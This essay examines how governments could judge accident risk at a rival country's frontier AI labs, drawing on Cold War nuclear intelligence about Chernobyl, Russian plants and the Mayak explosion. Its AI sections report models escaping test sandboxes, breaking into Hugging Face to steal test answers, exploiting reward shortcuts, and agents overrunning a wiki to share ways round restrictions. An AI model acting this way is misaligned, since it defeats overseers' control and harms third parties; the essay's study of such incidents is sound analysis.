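# Assessing the accident risk of a rival nation's frontier AI labs

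## Accident risk and hostile intent are different questions

A frontier AI lab builds AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. Nearly all of these labs are in two rival countries. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and, some months behind them, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China. Each government watches the other's labs, mostly to learn what the other side could deliberately do with their models, such as break into power grids or speed up weapons research. But a lab can also cause serious harm that neither its staff nor its government wanted. A lab's accident risk is the chance of such harm, weighted by its size. Estimating that risk from abroad is a separate task from judging a rival's intentions.

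### Threat assessments and accident assessments

A threat assessment combines capability (what the other side could do) and intent (whether its leaders mean to do it). In the foreword to its 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) described its task as early warning of changes to "adversary intent and capabilities". If either is missing, the threat is low. British nuclear weapons could destroy Washington, for example, but U.S. planners don't treat them as a threat because they don't expect Britain to attack.

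An accident assessment leaves intent out. It rests on the hazard, which is how much harm the facility could do if its safeguards failed, on the chance that they fail in a given period, and on the chance that staff contain the failure before the harm gets out. As a rough formula:

accident risk = hazard × chance of failure × (1 − chance of containment)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a facility's safeguards fail once in ten years and its staff contain nine failures out of ten. An accident then gets out about once a century. If the staff contain only half of the failures, one gets out every twenty years, though the plant and its safeguards are the same. A real facility can fail in many ways, so a careful analyst multiplies the rate of each kind of failure by the share that staff don't contain, then adds the results. These two figures also tend to rise together. Staff who let safeguards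 lapse are probably slow to notice a failure too, so an analyst who multiplies average figures as if they were unrelated will underestimate the risk.

Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows how much the two assessments can differ. The plant is among Washington's main concerns because enrichment can produce bomb material. During the US-led air campaign against Iran in early 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors confirmed damage to the plant's entrance buildings but did not expect any release of radiological material, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community. That judgement covered only the damage to the entrances, but it is consistent with the plant's design. An enrichment plant has no reactor core, and the uranium compound inside is mainly a chemical danger to people nearby. Natanz is therefore a serious threat but a low accident risk beyond its fence,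 while the opposite would be true of an ageing power reactor in a friendly country.

Capability matters to both assessments, since a model that could do more damage in hostile hands could usually do more damage by mistake. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the kind of risk American companies were debating. His remark concerns hazard, and if Chinese AI is not yet that advanced, this will change as Chinese labs catch up. It implies nothing about safety practice, which is what a lab's staff do to prevent, contain and stop failures. While intent is a matter for a few leaders, safety practice depends on hundreds of engineers, many of whom no intelligence service has ever had a reason to follow.

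### How developers build, test and release a frontier model

Engineers start with pre-training, in which they run software on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The software adjusts billions of numerical parameters (the model's "weights") until the model predicts text well. A model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in this and later training, is a rough guide to its abilities. Post-training then turns the text predictor into something that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Much of it consists of practice on problems whose answers a program can check, such as in mathematics or coding, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a correct answer. The program often checks only the answer and not how the model reached it, so a forbidden shortcut can earn the same reward as a legitimate solution. The Institute for Progress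 (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in August 2026 that people outside the companies still understand little about how this kind of training drives progress.

To practice long tasks, a model needs tools such as a command line, files, and sometimes a network connection. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an agent. Because models already act as agents during training, an accident can happen before a product is launched.

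Testing comes next or, more often, runs alongside. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can evade human control. Testers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and may switch off the model's safety restrictions to see the most it can do. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on Chinese emergency planning, describes such policies as combining tests before deployment with tiered safety measures planned in advance.

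A lab's own staff generally use a new model before any customer does. This internal deployment increasingly includes AI research, with models writing the code and running the experiments that produce their successors. The developer may then release the model as a closed model or with open weights. Customers use a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for trouble, change the model or withdraw it. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can run, test or alter it. Chinese developers have favoured open weights more than leading American developers have. Open weights let an outside government examine the model directly, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

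### What an accident at a lab could be

The gravest possibility is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot promptly stop. It could happen in training or in internal deployment. Definitions vary in strictness. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, reserve the term for a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* applies it more loosely, to situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An episode that ran for days before anyone stopped it would not meet the stricter definition but arguably would meet the looser one, so two governments could disagree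 about whether the same event was a loss of control.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method called indications and warning, which intelligence agencies use to watch for impending attacks. The analyst lists in advance the behaviours that would signal trouble, looks for documented instances, and assigns a warning level based on them. Their seven indicators include deception of operators, efforts to avoid shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work), with level 2 covering isolated incidents in working systems. The method suits the problem better than a conventional threat estimate because it needs no theory of anyone's motives. It is hard to apply abroad, since many of the telling instances would occur inside a lab and be recorded only in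 its internal logs.

A more limited accident is an unplanned escape from a test environment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) summarised OpenAI's report of one well-documented case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment with no internet access. Instead of solving the test, the models found previously unknown software flaws, moved across OpenAI's internal network and reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that the answers were stored at Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and datasets, and broke in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

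In terms of the formula, the sandbox was the safeguard, and it failed. Containment also worked poorly. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hack, which lasted days. The harm stayed small mainly because the models targeted test answers.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test sandbox of the British AI Security Institute in August. Thorbecke credits the finding to an American firm, Frontier Security. Because outsiders ran the test, the Kimi case is evidence about the model's behaviour but provides little evidence about Moonshot's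 precautions.

In the remaining type of accident, a developer releases a model without testing for a dangerous ability that it turns out to have. For example, a lab might publish open weights after testing the model's hacking skills but not its ability to help with pathogens. The lab makes its mistake on the day of release, though any harm may come months later and through somebody else's actions.

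### Theft, misuse and the blurred cases

Theft, sabotage and deliberate misuse count as threats rather than accidents because someone intends the harm. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American labs, and cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI on attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Better physical security and staff vetting address these threats but do much less about a model that misbehaves during an authorised test.

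Some cases are hard to classify. A government that steals a model's weights acts deliberately, but if it then runs the model without the original developer's monitoring and loses control of it, the result is an accident at the government's own site. A saboteur may try to make damage look like a failure. A developer may carelessly release a model, intending no harm, and a user may then cause harm with it on purpose. A workable rule is to ask what the lab's own people and its government meant to happen. Under this rule, the careless release counts as an accident at the lab, and the user who exploits it is a separate threat.

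An accident and an attack can look identical to the victim. When Hugging Face first announced an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, it did not know which model was behind it. Axios reported OpenAI's admission the following week. Until then, the stolen access and the probing of servers could have been the work of a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Had the agents come from a laboratory in Beijing, American officials would have had reason to suspect a deliberate attack, since the U.S. Intelligence Community calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. If a government mistakes an accident for an attack, its response can do more damage than the accident.

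A rival's accident also matters across borders because distance gives little protection. Fallout thins out as it travels, but an agent loose on the internet can reach a server on another continent as easily as one next door, and a copied model works as well as the original. RAND warns of disruption spreading across essential services and infrastructure networks. The cross-border cases so far are much milder. Sina's *这不是科幻电影！AI劫持网站建地下论坛 互称代号交流“越狱”经验 国家安全部披露详情* (2026), a summary of a notice from China's Ministry of State Security, reports that agents linked to OpenAI took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June 2026 and posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing test answers and ways round restrictions. Huxiu's *OpenAI三个月内两次暂停AI智能体训练，面临多次自主越狱与网络入侵事件* (2026) adds that agents got into an Australian government health portal in June. Huxiu was republishing a post from a WeChat account, so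 the details deserve some caution. If the accounts are right, accidents at one American company reached computers in two other countries within a couple of months, without serious harm in either.

The response to an AI accident can also be international. Justin Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that an American model went out of control and hacked an American company, and that a Chinese open model helped with the defence.

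### What an outside government can draw on

Satellite and aerial imagery shows buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. This helps analysts assess hazard, but hardly helps them assess how carefully people work inside. Intercepted communications might include engineers discussing a failed test or managers overruling them. Human sources, such as a current employee or a supplier, can describe habits that nobody writes down, though each sees only part of the organisation and may have reasons to exaggerate.

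Open-source intelligence is analysis of material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as papers, job adverts, company policies and commercial satellite images. It has long been used in this field. In a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Chang (2023) and a co-author said they had previously managed the open-source collection of Chinese scientific material at the CIA. The last source is official talks, in which a government learns what the other side is willing to admit. At a summit in September 2026, the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

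All of these sources can serve either assessment, but an intelligence service has to request the right information. IFP recommends that American agencies direct human and signals collection at Chinese regulators, lab executives, research leads, lab computer systems and chip companies. The purposes include warning when Chinese AI development poses "imminent risks" and where labs are flouting their risk-management commitments. Regulators and research leads are sensible targets for an accident assessment. The list would be stronger if it included the people who run the sandboxes and watch the monitoring alerts, who are very important to a study of containment even though they matter little to a study of Chinese strategy. Thorbecke judges that each side knows little about the risks of what the other is building.

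### How Washington and Beijing describe each other's labs

The Annual Threat Assessment is the main public statement of what American intelligence agencies worry about. The 2026 edition has about a page on AI, which focuses on competition. It calls China the most capable competitor and says China aims to displace the United States as global AI leader by 2030. Two passages touch on safety. One says it is essential that humans keep control of the machines, and the other, on military and intelligence uses, calls for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Neither passage mentions a foreign lab, and the document does not discuss the possibility of an accident at one.

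The omission is telling because the agencies do consider accidents elsewhere in the same document. They warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to the unintentional release of pathogens, and that Chinese patrols around disputed islands could raise the risk of accidents and inadvertent escalation, but they do not apply the same concern to AI labs. However, the assessment used information available up to 14 March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the agencies may well hold classified work on the subject. Still, the focus on threats continued into the summer. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models was part of the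 reason for the urgency.

The nearest thing to an official Chinese statement about an accident at an American lab is the Ministry of State Security's *AI开始“自己做决定”，国家安全部发出安全提醒* (2026), a public warning of 5 August about the OpenAI escape. It recounts the failure step by step, including the testers' decision to switch off some safety restrictions, and stresses that no human ordered the intrusion. The ministry calls closed models black boxes that may give no warning beforehand, resist interruption and leave investigators without answers. It wrongly says the testers turned to a Chinese model for the forensic work; The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face, the victim, did so.

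The warning is half complete as an accident assessment. It describes a hazard and a failure, then advises Chinese users to avoid foreign AI tools of unclear origin and keep secrets off the internet. It doesn't estimate how likely OpenAI is to fail again or how well the company could contain the next failure. The lesson about closed models also suits China, whose developers promote open ones. Ten days earlier, a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道* (2026), had presented the episode under a headline about a "rescue".

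Within six weeks the same ministry was using both framings. The Straits Times reported that on 13 September its minister, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a potentially serious danger to the computer networks that China most depends on. The ministry's notice about the German wiki, issued four days later, concerned agents that had strayed during tests.

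The Foreign Ministry's condemnation of "fearmongering", quoted in Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), is easy to misread. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and urged continued limits on chip sales to China, so he was objecting to an argument about the threat from China. The next day, Guo said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures against loss of control, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026).

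## How governments judged the safety of foreign nuclear plants

Governments have far more practice at judging foreign nuclear plants than foreign AI labs. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. At the end of that year the Soviet Union was running about forty other power reactors. Over the next 25 years American agencies wrote repeatedly about where the next accident might happen. Readers can now check much of this work against Soviet files and the findings of later visits.

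### What outsiders and the KGB knew before Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union operated. Its fuel sits in about 1,700 tubes inside a large block of graphite. Water boils in the tubes, and the steam drives the turbines. The graphite slows down neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and so keeps the chain reaction going. The water mostly absorbs neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer, so the power rises and boils more water, an effect engineers call a positive void coefficient. The RBMK also lacked a full containment, the sealed structure around most Western reactors that holds in radioactive material if the core fails.

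A foreign specialist who read Russian could have learned much about the dangers of the Chernobyl-type reactor. CIA analysts noted in *The Soviet Nuclear Power Program After the Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) that Soviet engineers had long known the reactor could become unstable at low power or after a sudden loss of coolant, and that articles in the industry's technical journals showed them working on the problem. In the 1970s, Finland bought two reactors of another Soviet type, the VVER, which resembles many Western models. Because it had doubts about Soviet designs, it installed a German control system, new safety valves and an American-style containment. Cochran and Bowling describe the Finnish case in *The Role of the G-7 in Shutting Down Dangerous Soviet-Designed Reactors*, a 1996 paper for an American environmental group.

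The CIA seems to have used its knowledge mainly to forecast electricity supply. Before the accident, it estimated that Soviet nuclear capacity would reach about 50,000 megawatts by 1990. Its June 1987 paper mentions no earlier estimate of the chance of an accident, though censors removed parts of the text before release. The analysts did cite the RBMK's record of more than 80 reactor-years without a serious incident (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

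A record that short is weak evidence of safety. If RBMKs had an accident every 27 reactor-years on average, the chance of 80 reactor-years without one would still be about one in twenty. At that rate, 14 running reactors would have an accident about every two years. The record also wasn't clean. Cochran and Bowling noted that single fuel channels in RBMKs had overheated and melted their fuel, and one such failure happened at Chernobyl's first unit in 1982.

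The KGB, the Soviet security service, had sources inside the country's nuclear industry. *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979), a memo from KGB chairman Yuri Andropov to the Communist Party's Central Committee, described foundation pillars at the second unit up to 150 millimetres out of line, gaps in the heavy concrete, and damaged waterproofing that workers had buried on a deputy director's orders. The Central Committee filed the memo away. In May 1983 A.I. Samoilov, an officer in the KGB's Moscow administration, named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the most dangerous plants in the country. He wrote in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (1983) that their early RBMK reactors had neither a containment nor a system for flooding the core in an emergency, and that adding a containment was practically impossible. According to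 Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's security service has since published 35 documents, including reports of problems at Chernobyl in each of the three years before the accident.

Samoilov picked the right plant, but he feared that an ageing coolant pipe would burst. The disaster instead began with a safety test, during which the operators bypassed several procedures while the reactor was unstable at low power. His main argument needed no secret source, since foreigners could find out that the RBMK had no containment. The KGB's advantage was knowing how people behaved. It knew about the buried waterproofing and about a 1982 cable fire at the Armenian plant, when staff panicked and left their posts, neither of which a foreign analyst would have learned about from Soviet journals.

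### The CIA's verdict on the repairs

In August 1987, a second CIA paper, *Chernobyl'*, examined the RBMK's dangerous features and what the Soviets had done about each.

The Soviets planned to weaken the positive void coefficient by gradually loading more highly enriched fuel over several years. In the meantime, they told operators to keep 70 to 80 control rods in the core instead of 30. The rods were themselves a hazard because they had graphite tips, which pushed water aside when a fully withdrawn rod entered the core and briefly raised the power. The CIA judged the repair for this problem effective. New switches stopped operators from pulling out the last 1.2 metres of a rod, and most if not all RBMKs probably had them already. Emergency shutdown still took about 20 seconds, compared with a few seconds in a Western reactor. In August 1986 the Soviets had told the International Atomic Energy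 Agency (IAEA) that they would develop a faster system, but a year later the CIA had no news of it. The analysts saw no feasible remedy for the lack of containment.

They called the overall Soviet response "largely cosmetic", which is harsher than these findings support. Limiting the rods' travel and keeping more of them in the core both addressed the sequence of events that had destroyed the reactor, and the same paper acknowledges that the changes would probably make a repeat less likely. But the hazard was as large as before. If more than two or three of the 1,700 channels burst at once, the pressure could destroy the core in a different way, and there was still no containment to hold in the radioactive material.

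The CIA judged the cause of the Chernobyl accident better than the international experts did. Moscow blamed "unimaginable" errors by the operators, but the head of the investigating commission had privately told the Politburo on 3 July 1986 that the design was also at fault (Savranskaya, 2020, *Top Secret Chernobyl*, citing Soviet records). The CIA similarly concluded in 1987 that the operators had set off the accident but the design had made it possible. The IAEA's safety advisers, who had worked largely from the Soviet account, revised their conclusions five years later in *INSAG-7*, after new information emerged.

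The agency also monitored the surviving reactors by satellite. Moscow announced that unit 1 had restarted on 1 October 1986, and images from the American Landsat satellite confirmed this five days later. Later images showed at least two unannounced shutdowns between October and early December, but did not show why the reactors had stopped. In June 1987 the analysts thought the intermittent operation suggested unsolved problems, but by August they acknowledged that it might have been part of a thorough check before full service.

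The CIA's forecasts for the Soviet programme were poor. It expected public opposition to have only a weak effect. It also expected 14 or 15 new large VVERs by the end of 1990, which would have raised the total from the six in service in 1985 to at least 20. The former Soviet republics had only 18 in 1996, according to Cochran and Bowling's figures.

### A yearly report on Russian nuclear safety

After the Soviet Union broke up, Congress made this kind of assessment a standing duty. Under the U.S. Code's *50 USC 404i*, the Director of National Intelligence had to send congressional leaders and the intelligence committees an annual report on Russia that discussed:

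- the government's ability to maintain its nuclear military forces;
- security arrangements at civilian and military nuclear facilities;
- the reliability of controls and safety systems at civilian nuclear facilities;
- the reliability of command and control over the nuclear military forces.

The report had to be unclassified, though the director could attach a classified annex. The question about civilian controls and safety systems is purely about accident risk. The question about command and control also concerns accident risk, since a failure there could launch a missile that no leader had ordered. The questions about security and Russia's ability to maintain its forces belong mainly to a threat assessment. The same law required a separate report on the threat of a nuclear, chemical or biological attack on the United States. Congress required that report, but not the one on Russian safety,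 to be a national intelligence estimate, the agencies' most formal kind of judgement, or something equally formal.

The reports fell behind schedule at first. The third came out in February 2002 and the fourth in December 2004, but by 2011 the agencies had reached the tenth. The 2011 report was unclassified, but a stamp on the public copy shows that the government released it in April 2016, in response to a freedom-of-information request.

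Four editions of the report, whose title begins *Annual Report to Congress on the Safety and Security of Russian Nuclear Facilities*, allow a comparison over nine years. The Director of Central Intelligence produced the first two (2002, 2004), and the Director of National Intelligence, who took over the task, produced the other two (2006, 2011).

| Evidence | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
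| Reactor design | RBMKs and older VVERs can never meet Western standards | Same verdict; seven old reactors near the end of their service lives | Same verdict | Same verdict; 11 RBMKs due to close before 2030 |
| Regulator | Not discussed in the main text | Merger into a larger body may weaken scrutiny | Regulator reports many minor violations but better safety overall | Independent since 2010; a former official calls its budget inadequate |
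| Staff discipline | Security gate left open; doubts that staff follow their own rules | Unpaid electricity bills leave too little for salaries and maintenance | Hazing, accidental shootings and suicides among guards | Same problems among guards |
| US-funded upgrades | Full upgrades expected to cover 21% of weapons-usable material by late 2001 | Slow progress; Russia may not sustain it | Work at navy warhead sites due to finish in 2006 | Main programme complete; upkeep still in doubt |
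| Access refused | Weapons complex, which holds most of the sensitive material | Same | Same | Plants that temporarily store some warheads |

Only the evidence on design consistently concerns power reactors. Most of what the agencies reported about staff, upgrades and access relates to guards, fences and stored bomb material, and so is evidence about theft. The summaries at the front of the 2004 and 2006 editions mention power plants only as possible targets for terrorists. The 2011 summary discusses a reactor accident, but that edition came out soon after the one at Fukushima in Japan. The law included a separate question about accidents, but the agencies mostly answered it with a few paragraphs at the back.

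### What could be seen from outside

Outsiders could study a reactor's design without visiting the plant, from technical literature and the reactors Moscow had exported. The regulator was also fairly visible. The 2004 merger was public, as was the 2010 presidential decree that made the agency independent after deadly accidents at a dam and a coal mine. The agencies relied on the regulator to disclose its own findings. The 2004 edition quotes a memorandum from Russian inspectors about "serious flaws" in the protection of nuclear sites, and a press release about anomalies in the accounting for nuclear material. The analysts worried that the merger would weaken scrutiny in Russia, which could also deprive them of one of their best sources. Staffing was harder to judge from public acts. Cochran and Bowling reported in 1996 that only 11 people regulated all the RBMKs.

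Evidence of what staff actually did came mostly through cooperation. *Nuclear Power in Eastern and Central Europe*, a Canadian parliamentary paper, observed that the Soviet breakup had opened the region to closer scrutiny. Western governments then began paying for safety improvements, and by May 1994 they had pledged about $785 million, according to *Nuclear Safety*, a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency. The aid paid for equipment and training, and it also brought Western engineers into direct contact with the operators.

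The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety in Ukraine and Russia* (1996) describes problems that visitors found at the plants. These problems could not have been inferred from the reactor's design, and satellite images would have shown almost none of them. Plants run in the Soviet tradition lacked adequate operating and maintenance procedures. In Ukraine nobody had done full safety analyses, so operators did not completely understand their reactors' safe limits. Managers had no accurate system for reporting faults and sharing the lessons with other plants. Money was so short that operators at Chernobyl, where two reactors were still running, reused fuel from a unit that had been shut since a fire in 1991.

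The 2002 edition describes a fence that the United States had paid for around a building that held weapons-usable material. GAO auditors found that staff routinely left its gate open and unguarded during the day because they considered the combination lock too much trouble. An analyst counting completed upgrades would still have recorded an improvement at that site.

However, American analysts learned most about the sites that were already improving, because cooperation went furthest at civilian institutes and navy sites. It made the least progress in the weapons complex, where Russia refused direct access to sensitive materials. These refusals are weak evidence of poor practice, because a state that fears spies will keep outsiders away from its weapons plants whether or not they are well run.

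The donors also had an interest in reporting success. The Department of Energy ran much of the American aid and wrote the 1996 assessment, though it let the IAEA comment on a draft. In a later report, also titled *Nuclear Safety*, GAO found that officials were trying to measure the aid's effect on safety and admitted that this was difficult. By 2000 GAO was warning that owners might use the aid to justify keeping the riskiest reactors open. Cochran and Bowling had already argued, more bluntly, that modest upgrades would prolong the lives of reactors that ought to close.

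### The Department of Energy's list of dangerous reactors

The most methodical attempt to rank foreign plants by accident risk came from the Department of Energy's intelligence office. In 1993 it set up a project to warn policymakers of imminent accidents at foreign commercial reactors, mainly Soviet-designed ones. A panel drawn from industry, universities, research, regulators and intelligence agencies devised the method. As the Department of Energy's *Most Dangerous Reactors* (1995) explains, analysts graded each plant on seven criteria:

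- plant design
- conduct of operations
- plant condition
- regulatory oversight
- external events
- support infrastructure
- the social and political environment

They then wrote two documents. A Reactor Risk Profile gave the plant an overall safety grade and explained it, so that policymakers would know which plants were unusually likely to have an accident. A Reactor Accident Consequence profile analyzed hypothetical accidents at a given site, with estimates of the share of radioactive material that would escape, the doses people would receive, the usual winds, and the population and industry nearby. The project assessed the likelihood of an accident separately from its severity, which the annual reports to Congress never did. It also considered how much the region depended on the plant for energy, which matters to a government deciding whether to press for closure.

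By February 1995 the analysts had surveyed nine plants and provisionally rated Chernobyl, Kozloduy in Bulgaria, Kola in Russia and Ignalina in Lithuania as the worst four. The grades measured relative proneness to accidents, so policymakers could use them to decide which plant to worry about first, but not to estimate how many years a plant was likely to run safely.

All four plants had reactors of the two types that Cochran and Bowling considered beyond repair, the RBMK and the oldest model of the VVER-440. A ranking by design alone would have put the same plants near the top. Design may have dominated the grades, or the plants with the worst designs may also have been badly run. Nine plants are too few to tell which. The other criteria would have been most useful for choosing among plants of the same type, where design can't explain a difference in risk.

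### Where design stood in for practice

All four annual reports say, in almost the same words, that RBMKs and older VVERs will never meet Western standards. This was true each time, but it described only the basic design and so could not reflect other changes in safety. Between 2002 and 2011 Russia kept up accident drills, reorganised its regulator and, after Fukushima, tested safety at every plant and announced an upgrade programme of about $530 million. Any of these might have changed the chance of an accident without changing the basic design. A reader who treated the statement as a measure of overall risk would have concluded that nothing had changed in nine years. An analyst who judges an AI lab by its chips alone would make a similar mistake.

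The agencies were more careful in judging plants that process nuclear material, where staff must prevent an accidental chain reaction through either written rules or physical controls. The 2002 edition reported that Russian plants mostly used physical controls, the more stringent kind. It did not assume that good design meant good practice, and questioned whether staff routinely followed their own rules.

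German unification in 1990 allowed an unusual check on outside analysts' pessimism about Soviet-designed reactors. The federal government took over five operating reactors in the former East Germany, along with their records and staff. It shut all five and cancelled three more that were under construction. One of the five was an improved VVER-440, the same model that Finland had modified and kept running. With complete access, the German government reached a conclusion at least as severe as the outside analysts', although Germany also had stricter standards and could more easily do without the electricity.

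The absence of another Chernobyl is weak evidence about how safe the remaining RBMKs were. Russia had 11 RBMKs in 1996 and 11 in 2011, which comes to about 165 reactor-years without a major accident. If the true rate was one major accident in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 85 percent. If the reactors were ten times safer, it would be about 98 percent, so the accident-free record barely helps to decide between the two rates. The warnings may also have helped to prevent the accidents they described, since they were one reason Western governments paid for repairs and training. The analysts were right about how much harm an RBMK could do, but their judgement of how likely one was to fail remains largely untested.

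## How hidden nuclear accidents were found out

A past accident should be easier to judge from abroad than a possible future one, but outsiders must first learn of it, and the government responsible may not tell them. The Soviet Union concealed a 1957 nuclear waste explosion for three decades and the Chernobyl disaster for almost three days. In 2017 a Russian state company denied any part in a radioactive cloud that had drifted over Europe. In each case outsiders worked out much of what had happened without official help.

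### The waste explosion at Mayak

In September 1957, a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the nuclear complex near Kyshtym in the Ural Mountains where the Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bombs. According to the *Database of radiological incidents and related events* from Johnston's Archive, the wind carried about 2 million curies of radioactivity north-east (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second). The worst of the fallout landed in a strip 105 kilometres long and about 5 kilometres wide. Soviet authorities evacuated about 600 people within ten days and about 10,180 within eighteen months, but did not announce the accident.

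The CIA heard rumours of the accident within eight months. *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American civilian reactors, reproduces several of the CIA's reports. In May 1958 the CIA recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province, where Mayak is. According to a March 1959 report, food shops in the town of Kamensk-Uralsky had closed after an accident at a nearby nuclear plant, and leading citizens had angered their neighbours by wearing small radiation counters. Another informant described burned villages whose inhabitants had left with only the clothes they were wearing.

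Some of this was accurate. The fallout did drift towards Kamensk-Uralsky, for example. But the informants dated the explosion anywhere from 1957 to the early 1960s, and none could explain it. One said a blast had wrecked part of the plant but didn't know whether the blast was nuclear or chemical.

The public learned of the explosion nineteen years later, in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had erupted in the Urals and killed hundreds of people. Sir John Hill, head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as science fiction. A month later Lev Tumerman, a Soviet biophysicist who had emigrated to Israel, said he had driven through the area in about 1960. He described road signs telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres, and houses with only their chimneys still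 standing.

Medvedev at first placed the accident near Blagoveshchensk, more than 300 kilometres west of the real site at Mayak. CIA imagery analysts searched near Blagoveshchensk in December 1976 and correctly found no waste burial ground, but this had no bearing on whether there had been an explosion at Mayak.

### Working backwards from ecology papers

Medvedev then turned to Soviet scientific journals. He expected biologists to have used such a large contaminated area for research, and he found many papers on how radioactive substances move through lakes, soil and animals. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, checked his reasoning against at least 115 of these papers. Only one named even the province where the work was done, and the authors described the sites only as experimentally contaminated. Stanley Auerbach, who ran Oak Ridge's environmental research,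 explained the analysis to American regulators in May 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) contains the transcript and the team's original article.

The contaminated sites were too large for a deliberate experiment. Two of the lakes covered 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres, and a third between 10 and 20. Biologists had caught more than a quarter of a tonne of pike in one lake in seven months, which only a large lake could supply. They had also collected 21 contaminated deer, presumably from a bigger herd that would need a lot of land. Even on the most cautious assumptions, the contaminated area had to be well over 25 square kilometres, far larger than any site scientists were known to have contaminated on purpose for research.

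The doses were also too high for a planned experiment. The soil held up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, thousands of times the fallout from weapons tests and enough to damage chromosomes. Scientists who want to trace strontium through a food chain use much less, because sick animals distort the results. An experimenter would also have spread the strontium evenly, but in one plot of 100 by 100 metres it was scattered almost at random. The team concluded that the biologists were making use of unplanned contamination.

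The mix of isotopes in the contamination indicated what kind of facility it came from. Spent reactor fuel contains strontium-90 and caesium-137 with roughly equal radioactivity, and the ratio hardly changes over time because both have half-lives of about 30 years. The Soviet land studies reported more than 100 times as much strontium as caesium. A nuclear explosion or a burst reactor would have scattered both, so the caesium must have been removed earlier, during chemical processing. Auerbach suggested that either a hot process had boiled it off or the plant had extracted it to make radiation sources for sterilising food.

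Another isotope, cerium-144, indicated the age of the waste because it loses half its radioactivity in about nine months. In ordinary reactor waste, it is about 14 times as radioactive as strontium-90 after 350 days, 9.6 times after 500 days and 5.7 times after 700. One lake study started with a ratio of 10 to 1, which corresponds to waste about 500 days old, though the team allowed a range of one to two years. That age counted against Medvedev's theory that the material came from a store of old, long-lived waste.

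To find the location, the team compared the trees, animals, soils and lakes in the papers with Soviet descriptions of the country's regions. Auerbach told the regulators that only one area, in Chelyabinsk province, had this combination. In their article, published shortly before, he and his colleagues had been more cautious, saying they needed more sources to define the site properly.

They also admitted that the papers alone could not prove there had been an accident, since years of dumping waste into rivers might have had similar effects. Tumerman's account and the CIA reports made an airborne release seem more likely, and had already suggested where to look. The papers still contributed a great deal, because they could leave out the place and the cause but needed the species, catches and isotope readings to have any scientific content. AI researchers have a similar problem, because a paper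 about a model's misbehaviour is of little use unless it describes the conditions that produced it.

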